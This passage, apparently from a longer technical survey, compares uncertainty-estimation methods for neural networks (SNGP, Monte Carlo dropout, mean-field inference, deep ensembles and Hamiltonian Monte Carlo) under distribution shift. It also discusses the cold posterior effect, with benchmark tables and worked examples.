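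They compared SNGP with a plain network, with versions that had only one of the two changes, and with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. The image networks were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The chatbot network was trained to assign requests to 150 services and had to detect requests that fitted none of them. The figures are AUROC values.

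| Known inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Plain | Normalization only | Gaussian process only | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| Chatbot requests | Requests outside its services | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |

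SNGP beat the plain network in all four tests and the ensemble in three, while running one network only once per prediction. On photographs, nearly all the gain came from the Gaussian process layer, and spectral normalization alone had no visible effect. On chatbot requests, each change helped, and the two together helped most.

### Later tests of distance awareness

Independent tests by Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, were less favourable. They tested whether such methods are more uncertain when they misclassify blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images of known classes. On altered CIFAR-10 images, SNGP separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.782 for an ordinary network's entropy, 0.850 for an ensemble and 0.866 for dropout. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain,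 SNGP scored 0.853 and the ordinary network 0.854. SNGP was still the best of the single-network methods they tested. DDU, which combines spectral normalization with an estimate of how densely the training data fill the feature space, scored 0.467 on the driving scenes, worse than guessing.

A recent benchmark contradicts the original result on unfamiliar classes. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, trained SNGP and a plain network on CIFAR-10. SNGP had the lower AUROC on both similar novel images (0.847 against 0.872) and very different ones (0.884 against 0.912), and it also did worse on ImageNet. They used different network architectures from Liu and colleagues and may have scored uncertainty differently, so the comparison does not show why the results differ. But SNGP's original advantage on CIFAR-10 was only one or two hundredths, and a change of set-up was evidently enough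 to reverse it.

SNGP does well when distance is the right thing to measure. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) generated outputs from known priors for the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, which let them compute the correct epistemic uncertainty. SNGP was among the best two of 17 methods, with a rank correlation of 0.65 with the correct values. A similar method without spectral normalization reached 0.38, although its output layer also differed. Adding spectral normalization to other methods helped those that estimate uncertainty from one network's features, but not ensembles or dropout.

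Wizgall and colleagues also trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether uncertainty could identify red wines. SNGP's AUROC was 0.976, but simply measuring distance from the training data, without a network, gave 0.982. They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, close to chance, and an ensemble did best at 0.666. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine still reached 0.954, so they were easy to tell apart. Distance awareness therefore detects novel inputs only when they are farther from the training data than ordinary ones.

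### Choosing a distance for images

The Euclidean distance between images' pixel values often doesn't match what people would call similar. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel switches 20 pixels off and 20 on, a distance of √40, or 6.3. Adding a bar of 8 pixels at the top turns it into a 7, at a distance of √8, or 2.8. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 5, conditioned on the original 1, has a posterior variance of 0.80 at the shifted 1 and 0.27 at the 7.

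Liu and colleagues' definition requires a distance suited to the data, such as similarity of meaning for sentences. But Postels and colleagues point out that spectral normalization ties the features to ordinary distance between inputs. If the features follow that distance closely, they have the same problem as with the 7, and if they follow it only loosely, they can collapse. Postels and colleagues found that stronger regularization of this kind did not reliably improve detection or calibration, and they suspect the choice of distance is why.

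More recent experiments have had mixed results. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found no consistent benefit from extending spectral normalization to more layers of a network that classifies brain signals. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), adding both spectral normalization and residual connections raised one ensemble's AUROC on house numbers from 0.544 to 0.628. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that SNGP assigned higher entropy to images from outside its training distribution.

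SNGP's largest gain in Liu and colleagues' tests was on chatbot requests. The network for that task started from BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text, so its features probably reflected similarity of meaning before it was trained on any requests. The image networks learned their features only from the labelled photographs.

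## Dropout, variational inference and ensembles under shift

SNGP gets its uncertainty from one network with a modified output layer. A more common approach keeps the architecture unchanged and averages several predictions for the same input. Monte Carlo dropout produces these predictions by randomly changing one trained network, mean-field variational inference by sampling weights from a simple distribution, and a deep ensemble by training several networks separately.

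### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, the program switches off each hidden unit with probability p and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p). In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on after training. The user passes the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and averages the results. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this roughly corresponds to variational inference with an unusual family of distributions, in which each unit's weights are either their trained values or zero.

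The method needs no extra training, but Ian Osband objected that the spread of its predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, suppose a model's only weight is the constant it predicts, dropout removes that weight with probability 0.2, and the observations average 10. Minimizing squared error then makes the model predict 10 when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. These predictions have a standard deviation of 4, however many observations there are. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is wide, the exact posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.32 with ten observations to 0.0003 with ten million.

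A network can reduce this spread by dividing its output among many units. With a hundred interchangeable units, the standard deviation is about 0.5, but it still does not depend on the number of observations. Someone could lower p as the data grow, but the posterior would then contract because of the tuning.

### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, chosen from some family to maximize

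average over q of ln p(D | w) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior, a penalty for moving away from it. The best q is the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the posterior. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Training adjusts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight, and a draw is μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number.

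Assuming that the weights are independent rules out correlations between them, which can account for most of the uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts w₁ + w₂ at every training input, both weights have standard normal priors, and there are 100 observations with a noise variance of 1. The data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference.

| Quantity | Prior variance | Exact posterior variance | Mean-field variance |
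|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ + w₂ | 2 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| w₁ − w₂ | 2 | 2 | 0.020 |

The exact posterior is a long, narrow ridge of weight pairs (w₁, w₂) with nearly the same sum. The divergence heavily penalizes the mean-field approximation q for putting probability off the ridge, so q shrinks until it fits inside. If the prediction at a new input is w₁ − w₂, the exact posterior keeps all the prior uncertainty there, but the mean-field variance is a hundred times too small.

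### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of M copies of a network, all trained on the same data but each with different random initial weights and a different order of training examples. Every member is an ordinary trained network, close to a MAP solution. Training and prediction both take M times as much computation as for one network.

Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensembles nevertheless approximate Bayesian averaging well. The predictive integral covers many separate regions of weight space, and networks from different regions can represent different functions. Suppose half the posterior probability lies in a region where networks give class A a probability of 0.99, and half in a region where they give it 0.01. Sampling around one solution gives about the same answer however many draws one takes, and mean-field inference usually covers only one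 region. Two separately trained networks may land in different regions, and their predictions would then average to 0.50, the correct posterior average.

An ensemble still leaves out the spread within each region. It also weights its members equally, so each region's weight is proportional to how often training ends there, which may differ from the region's posterior probability.

### Uncertainty between two clusters

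Independence between weights can limit uncertainty estimates in networks with one hidden layer. Foong and Burt (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that in some simple cases neither mean-field inference nor dropout can give much higher uncertainty between two well-separated clusters of data than at the clusters.

For dropout on the hidden units, a short calculation gives the reason. If h_j(x) is the output of unit j and w_j its output weight, the variance of the prediction is

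variance(x) = [p/(1 − p)] × Σⱼ w_j² h_j(x)²

A ReLU unit's output is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so its square curves upwards, and so does the sum. Between any two of its points, such a curve never rises above the straight line joining them. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 between them, however wide the gap. Independent normal output weights give a sum of the same form.

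Correlated weights can avoid this limit. For example, three units could start to rise at −1, 0 and 1 and have output weights a, −2a and a, where a is a standard normal random number. Their contributions add up to a tent of height a between −1 and 1 and cancel everywhere else.

| Variance at input | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent weights, same individual variances | 0 | 1 | 8 | 26 |

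The independent version can become certain at 1 only by shrinking the variances of the weights, which also removes the uncertainty at 0.

Foong and Burt found strong experimental evidence that exact inference does not have this fault. Exact inference still does not guarantee enough uncertainty in the gap, since D'Angelo and Henning's sampled ReLU networks made predictions similar to one another in regions without data. For deeper networks, Foong and Burt proved that both approximations can in principle represent flexible uncertainty, but training often led to approximations with much the same fault.

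### Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on photographs altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. The ensembles had ten members. They included a non-Bayesian baseline, temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant chosen to give good calibration on unaltered validation images.

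The table gives the expected calibration error for the median corruption and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the corruptions exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
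| Mean-field inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Mean-field, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased, but the ensemble held up best. Dropout matched the ensemble on the median CIFAR-10 corruption and fell behind on the harder ones. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage probably did not come from its larger number of weights. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

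Mean-field inference was hard to train on large networks, and the researchers have no ImageNet result for it. Even on CIFAR-10, they used it for only one layer in each residual branch and removed a standard component of the network. The implementations compared in the table therefore differ in more than how they approximate the posterior.

The ranking also depended on the task. Mean-field inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, although it was the least accurate on ordinary digits. It failed badly on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in that dataset by replacing categories at random, and dropout overtook the ensemble on their main measure of prediction quality once they had replaced more than 60%.

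They also tested the networks on inputs from classes missing from the training data. Most networks trained on digits gave confident predictions for pictures of letters. When networks trained on online discussion posts about ten topics were tested on posts about ten others, only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics. For CIFAR-10 networks shown house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy. But dividing every score by a constant above 1 also raises the entropy of ordinary inputs, so high average entropy on unfamiliar inputs does not mean that a threshold can separate them from ordinary ones.

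The hardest test used DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 0.9 confidence were correct when the test set mixed known and unknown classes.

### Eye disease more severe than any in training

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Specialists grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative). Grades 2 and above count as sight-threatening, and patients with them need to see an ophthalmologist. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to decide whether a photograph shows sight-threatening disease. In one test, they trained the networks on 33,545 images of grades 0 to 2 and evaluated them on 3,524 images of grades 3 and 4.

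The researchers measured accuracy on these severe cases, then again after referring the half with the highest entropy to a human expert. They also measured how well entropy separated the severe cases from ordinary test images. The ensembles had three members, and the figures are averages over six runs.

| Method | Accuracy on severe cases | After referring half | AUROC for detecting severe cases |
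|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 0.440 |
| Mean-field inference | 71.5% | 86.7% | 0.513 |
| Dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 0.349 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 74.5% | 89.8% | 0.568 |
| Ensemble of radial mean-field networks | 54.4% | 58.0% | 0.797 |

(Radial mean-field inference is a variant that changes how the program draws the weights.)

Dropout was by far the best single-network method for diagnosis. It missed about 480 of the 3,524 cases, and about nine of the 1,762 left after referral. Yet it was the worst in the table at detecting that the cases came from unseen grades, with an AUROC well below chance. The radial ensemble detected this best but was the worst at diagnosis, missing nearly half the cases.

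This reversal makes sense because "sight-threatening" is the correct label for severe disease. Many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of those in moderate cases, so a network that has learned the moderate signs can be confident and right about severe cases. If a new grade required a different label, the same low entropy would be dangerous. The test therefore shows that entropy can identify probable errors without identifying unfamiliar cases. A hospital that wants to detect new conditions should not choose a method by its referral results.

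Ensembling plain networks barely changed accuracy on severe cases, and the ensemble's apparent disadvantage after referral is about the size of the statistical error. Before referral, an ensemble of dropout networks reached 87.4% accuracy, slightly better than a single dropout network.

### Patients from another country

In another test, Band and colleagues trained models on 35,126 images from the United States and evaluated them on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. The models' classes still include the correct label for every image. Referring images at random would not change the expected accuracy on the rest.

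| Method | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India | India, after referring 50% | India, after referring 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Dropout | 90.9% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 90.3% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field inference | 85.7% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

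Dropout's referrals were now almost useless, while mean-field inference, the method in the table that was least accurate on American images, produced some of the best. A hospital choosing a method by its performance on the hospital's own patients would have picked dropout. Across all 12 methods in the benchmark, the AUROC for recognizing the Indian images as out of distribution ranged from 0.365 to 0.524, so none was much better than guessing.

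The networks improved when the researchers used a small set of Indian images to select training settings, such as the learning rate, but not for the training itself. As with Silvestro and Andermann's held-out classes, this remedy requires examples of the kind of shift that will occur in use.

### A broader comparison from 2026

These two benchmarks are older, and no ranking of the methods held across all their tests. The more recent comparison by Wizgall and colleagues, in which SNGP did well, covered 312 regression tasks. It included ensembles and dropout but not mean-field inference. Across the 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The ranking of the methods was fairly stable across datasets, types of noise and priors.

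Ensembles did not top that ranking, but they did best in the wine test with matched distances. Networks trained on resampled data came second, with an AUROC of 0.639, and dropout reached only 0.528. Separately trained networks disagreed more on the red wines, while the estimates of the two methods that best tracked epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. A method that detects one kind of novelty well may therefore be a mediocre measure of epistemic uncertainty, and vice versa.

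For all the methods, the estimates followed the spread of the correct posterior more closely than they followed the expected error of the model's own prediction. That error also includes bias, which the spread of a model's predictions cannot measure.

### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain how bias can be counted as aleatoric uncertainty instead of epistemic. They generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly with little noise on the left and is smooth with much more noise on the right. An ensemble had to predict both the curve and the amount of noise. Regularization, which discourages complicated functions, made all its members smooth over the oscillations in the same way. Because the members agreed, the epistemic estimate stayed low. The ensemble treated the large remaining errors as noise, so its aleatoric estimate was too high.

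When a network learns the noise variance from its own errors, the estimate approaches

learned variance = (true mean − predicted mean)² + true noise variance

At x = 0.2, on the left of their curve, the true mean is −0.91 and the noise variance is 0.0016. If every member predicted 0 there, the learned variance would be 0.83, about 500 times too high, and the epistemic variance would be zero. A user would conclude that more data could not help, although a more flexible model and enough data would remove nearly all the error.

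The total uncertainty in this example is still high because the errors appear during training. A user who looks only at the total would get a suitable warning. But a class missing from the training data produces no such errors during training, so a network can't learn to treat that class as noisy.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that ensembles leave out part of the variance. All members are trained on the same dataset, so their disagreement measures only the effect of random choices during training. To estimate the missing part, the researchers generated 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across all 200 networks than within an ordinary ensemble of ten. By this standard, other methods also underestimated the variance, including training networks on resampled versions of one dataset.

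Whether this is a fault depends on what epistemic uncertainty should measure. A Bayesian posterior is conditional on the observed data, so it does not average over other datasets that might have been collected. Wizgall and colleagues make the related criticism that averaging over hypothetical datasets does not capture what the particular sample leaves uncertain. But the objection about bias applies under either view.

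### Disagreement that depends on the training procedure

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. But Young shows that an ensemble's disagreement can be too high as well as too low, because it depends on how training works.

It can be too high when a model has more weights than the data can determine. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Changing w₂ never affects the training error, so gradient descent leaves it at its random initial value. At the new input (0, 1), the prediction is just that initial value. If the initial weights have standard deviation α and the prior has standard deviation τ, then

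ensemble variance = α²
exact posterior variance = τ²

The two agree only if α equals τ. An initial scale ten times too large or too small makes the ensemble's variance a hundred times too large or too small. Young proves the general version for linear models without noise. In an experiment with 60 weights and 20 observations, ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

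This result also supports a limited version of Wilson and Izmailov's argument. Osband and colleagues showed in 2018 that ensembles can produce genuine posterior samples if the initial weights come from the prior and training keeps each member tied to its starting point. Ordinary training meets neither condition. In the linear example, even a small amount of weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, would eventually pull w₂ to zero in every member. The members would then all agree, although the data contain no information about w₂.

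Ensemble members can also stop disagreeing because training succeeds. Young considers networks trained on many simulated tasks to predict directly from a dataset. In a noisy version of the two-location example, the correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats, and the best prediction at the second location is one half. As training improved, all eight members approached that prediction, and the ensemble's epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats. The members' averaged prediction was right, but the standard split would attribute nearly all the uncertainty to noise. An ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset lies between this case and the linear one, so we can't use either result to predict how much the members of a particular image-classifier ensemble will disagree.

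### A frequentist defence of ensembles

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* defends ensembles without assuming that their members are posterior samples. It starts from the bootstrap, which trains a network on each of many randomly reweighted versions of the dataset. The paper proves that, with enough data, the disagreement among these networks approaches the Bayesian mutual information. For two classes, both are approximately

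v / [2p(1 − p)]

where p is the true probability of one class and v is the variance of its estimate. Since v shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so does the epistemic uncertainty.

The paper then splits the bootstrap's disagreement into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to random choices during training. An ordinary ensemble approximately measures the second part, with a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 across four datasets. The last column gives the approximate share of the total due to reweighting, which an ordinary ensemble leaves out.

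| Dataset | Training examples | Data part relative to training part | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 23% |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 27% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 40% |

These results are consistent with the claim by Jiménez and colleagues that ensembles measure only the uncertainty from training randomness, but they suggest that this is usually the larger part of the uncertainty. The part that ensembles leave out matters most for the skin lesions, where training data are scarce.

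The proof assumes that the model contains the truth and that enough data would identify the correct weights. The paper acknowledges that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. There is also a gap between the proof and the experiments. If the data determined the weights and training found the best fit, different random starts would lead to the same predictions and the training part would vanish, but it was the larger part in all four experiments.

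The assumptions also rule out the cases where the other objections apply. In Young's linear example, more data of the same kind never identify w₂. A model also cannot contain the truth about a class missing from its list.

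## Near-exact sampling on image and text classifiers

Dropout, mean-field inference and ensembles all replace the posterior with something easier to compute. When their uncertainty is poor, the fault may lie in the replacement or in the posterior itself. Researchers can tell which by sampling the posterior as accurately as their computers allow. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues made the first prominent attempt in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They found that averaging the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior gave worse results than using one ordinary network, and that predictions improved when they made the posterior artificially sharper.

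### Temperature and the cold posterior effect

Temperature, T, controls the sharpness:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a T below 1 gives a "cold" posterior. If one setting of the weights has three times the posterior density of another, cooling to T = 0.1 raises the ratio to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. As T approaches zero, only the settings with the highest density remain. Cooling has the same effect as counting every training example 1/T times and raising the prior to the power 1/T. If the prior and likelihood were right and the inference exact, T = 1 should do at least as well on average as any other temperature.

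Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posteriors of two networks: a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. On the images, accuracy improved markedly once the temperature T fell below 0.1, and stayed high even at 0.0001. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. They also showed that other researchers had been cooling their posteriors for years, in one case because of a programming mistake.

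They then looked for the cause. They largely ruled out bad sampling, because on small networks with artificial data their sampler agreed with a more exact one and T = 1 was best. They also suspected the usual standard normal prior. A single draw from it typically gave high probability to the same few classes across the whole CIFAR-10 training set. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. They questioned the use of approximating the posterior more accurately if the posterior itself is poor.

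### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tested the posterior with far more computation, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the network's weights as the position of a ball on a landscape. The landscape's height is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, so probable weights lie in the valleys. The program pushes the ball in a random direction, lets it roll without friction for a fixed time, and proposes its final position as the next sample. The ball's momentum can carry it over ridges, so it travels much farther than a random walk would in the same number of steps.

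A computer follows this motion in small steps, using the slope to update the speed and the speed to update the position. Exact motion would conserve the total energy H, the height plus the energy of movement, but the steps introduce small errors. The program therefore accepts the new position with probability

min(1, exp(H before − H after))

If it rejects the position, it counts the old weights again. With this correction, the samples follow the posterior exactly in the long run.

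Sampling takes so much computation because the slope depends on every training example, so each small step requires a full pass through the training data, called an epoch. Izmailov and colleagues simulated each trajectory for π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, which would produce independent samples if the posterior were a round normal distribution. On CIFAR-10 that took 70,248 steps per sample. They ran three chains of 290 samples each, or about 61 million epochs in total, while the ordinary networks in their comparison trained for 500. Even with 512 processors built for neural networks, each sample took about an hour.

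They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept 720 networks. They also switched off data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped or cropped copies of the images, because it has no clear meaning as a likelihood.

### Checking the chains

Izmailov and colleagues computed a statistic called R̂ to check whether the chains had settled on the same distribution. It compares the variance of the samples pooled from all chains with the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means that samples from a single chain vary about as much as the pooled samples. For the predicted probabilities on test data, R̂ was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the reviews.

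R̂ was very large for some weights, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space. That may be harmless, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. But the researchers acknowledge that no check can rule out that the chains missed a region holding most of the posterior probability.

In the checks on predictions, one chain chose the same class as the average of the other two on 94% of ordinary test images and 86% of corrupted versions. Blurred images more often leave the top classes nearly tied, which would explain some of the drop, but good agreement on familiar inputs does not guarantee equal agreement on unfamiliar ones.

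### Results on familiar, corrupted and novel images

The corrupted images in the table are CIFAR-10 test photographs with the same 16 alterations that Ovadia and colleagues used. "Langevin sampling" is a Markov chain method that uses less computation by estimating the slope from small batches of data and skipping the accept-or-reject step. The last column shows how often a method's predicted class matched that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ordinary test images.

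| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

On ordinary images, the near-exact posterior at T = 1 did best. It also had the highest accuracy and gave the correct labels the highest probability on CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. These results contradict the idea that the posterior is simply a bad predictor. But the lack of augmentation probably held the ordinary network back. Wenzel and colleagues trained a comparable network with augmentation, on all 50,000 images instead of 40,960, and it reached 92.2% accuracy.

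The ensemble matched the sampled predictions more closely than mean-field inference did, although many researchers consider ensembles non-Bayesian. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's defence of ensembles, at least on familiar images.

On corrupted images the order reversed, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo came last. A refined version of Langevin sampling agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more often than the plain version did (92.7%), but it was less accurate on corrupted images, at 76.4%. Approximating the posterior more closely therefore reduced accuracy, so the problem here was the posterior itself. It leaves some weights undetermined because the training images give no information about them, and those weights affect predictions once the images are corrupted.

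To detect novel classes, the researchers used the highest class probability and compared it with two specialized detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method. ODIN adjusts the softmax probabilities and slightly alters the input to better separate known from novel images. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class average, relative to their normal spread. CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes for all the detectors, and the figures are AUROC values.

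| Novel images | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

Near-exact sampling did slightly better than the ensemble in both tests. But it did much worse than the Mahalanobis distance on house numbers, which look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 and should have been easier to detect. Approximating the posterior therefore does not explain most of the shortfall. The choice of score may explain part of it, since the highest class probability measures only uncertainty about the label.

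Sampling was more useful for flagging uncertainty in a small regression test, in which a network learned a curve from three separated groups of points. Predictions from both chains were uncertain in the gaps, and the true curve stayed within three standard deviations of the average prediction. But the researchers had generated the curve from the same architecture and prior they used for inference, so the model contained the true curve.

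### What causes the cold posterior effect?

Izmailov and colleagues reran the image experiment using Wenzel and colleagues' code. With data augmentation, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1%. Without augmentation, cooling lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2%. On the film reviews, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate at T = 1 than at any other temperature they tried. They concluded that the benefit of cooling is largely an artefact of augmentation.

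Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explained how augmentation could do this. Suppose the program picks one of K altered copies of an image at random each time it uses that image. In the long run, the sampler averages the log-likelihood over the copies, so each copy counts as only 1/K of an observation. If the copies were as informative as K separate images, the result would be a warm posterior with T = K, and cooling to T = 1/K would correct it. Identical copies would need no correction. Real copies fall in between, and more varied ones should need more cooling. This matched the experiments, in which simple flips worked best at T = 1, random crops at T between 0.01 and 0.1, and a very diverse set of alterations at T = 0.0001 or below.

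Reliable labels are another reason to cool the posterior, besides augmentation. A standard classifier has no setting for how reliable the labels are, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that it greatly overestimates label noise. Suppose an image has 100 possible classes and a uniform prior over its class probabilities. As with a bag of marbles with 100 listed colours and one draw, the observed label gets a probability of only 2/101, or about 2%. At T = 0.01 the label counts as 100 draws, and its probability rises to 101/200, or 50.5%. Setting each α to 0.01 instead of 1 also gives 50.5%, without any cooling. A real network shares its weights across images, so its actual confidence will differ, but the example shows how a cold posterior can express a belief that the labels are clean.

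When Kapoor and colleagues built an approximate version of this low-α prior into a network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was roughly the same at every temperature, even with data augmentation. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) objected in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* that the approximation had changed the likelihood as well as the prior. Their own version, which changes only the prior, nearly matched a cold posterior.

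In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) traced the clean labels to how people build image collections. Suppose a collection keeps an image only if S people independently give it the same label. The likelihood of that agreement is p^S, where p is the probability that one person gives the label. This equals the likelihood of a single label cooled to T = 1/S. Aitchison tested this theory on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. Cooling helped strongly when the network learned from one label per image, but hardly at all when it learned from all 50. Adding random errors to the labels weakened the effect of cooling and eventually reversed it.

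Curation can't be the whole explanation, because Izmailov and colleagues found that the effect vanished on CIFAR-10 when augmentation was off, though the data were just as curated. Augmentation may not be the whole explanation either. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, gave augmentation a valid likelihood and still found the effect. Kapoor and colleagues replied that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since nobody labels a photograph by considering all its altered copies. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that curation, augmentation and the prior can each produce the effect alone.

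*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect appears only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it does not fit the training data closely enough. Underfitting would then be a symptom that the cases share, rather than their common cause. Cooling also helped outside image classification in *Priors Matter* (2025), where agents learning to play simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures, even though their training involved no curated image labels.

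Approximate inference can also make cooling improve predictions. Cheng and colleagues turned off data augmentation and tested temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Mean-field methods still improved markedly when cooled, while ensemble-like methods that push their members' weights apart stayed fairly stable. They suggest that mean-field inference can overstate the variance of predictions, which cooling partly corrects. A benefit from cooling is therefore weak evidence against the exact posterior unless the sampling is good and the data are unaugmented. In the experiments that met both conditions, the benefit largely disappeared.

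### The probability that cooling leaves over

Wenzel and colleagues objected that a cooled likelihood is not a proper distribution over classes, because its probabilities no longer sum to one. They noted that the remainder could go to an extra class that never occurs in the training data, but rejected this reading as incoherent. Kapoor and colleagues think an unobserved class may be reasonable.

But it would not detect novel classes. At T = 0.5, a cat-and-dog classifier squares its probabilities. If they are 0.5 and 0.5, the squares sum to 0.5 and leave 0.5 for the extra class. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, only about 0.02 is left. So if the network confidently labelled a fox as a dog, the extra class would get almost no probability. In Aitchison's theory, the remainder is more naturally the probability that the people labelling the image would disagree.

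### Does the scale of the prior matter?

Wenzel and colleagues blamed the normal prior, but Izmailov and colleagues found that its variance made little difference unless it was very small, which hurt performance. They tested a wide range of variances on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, using a shorter chain of 40 samples for each, and every variance they tried beat an ordinary network. The prior's shape also mattered little. On the reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a normal prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two normals and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which allows more large weights. They concluded that the architecture affects which functions are plausible more than the weight prior does.

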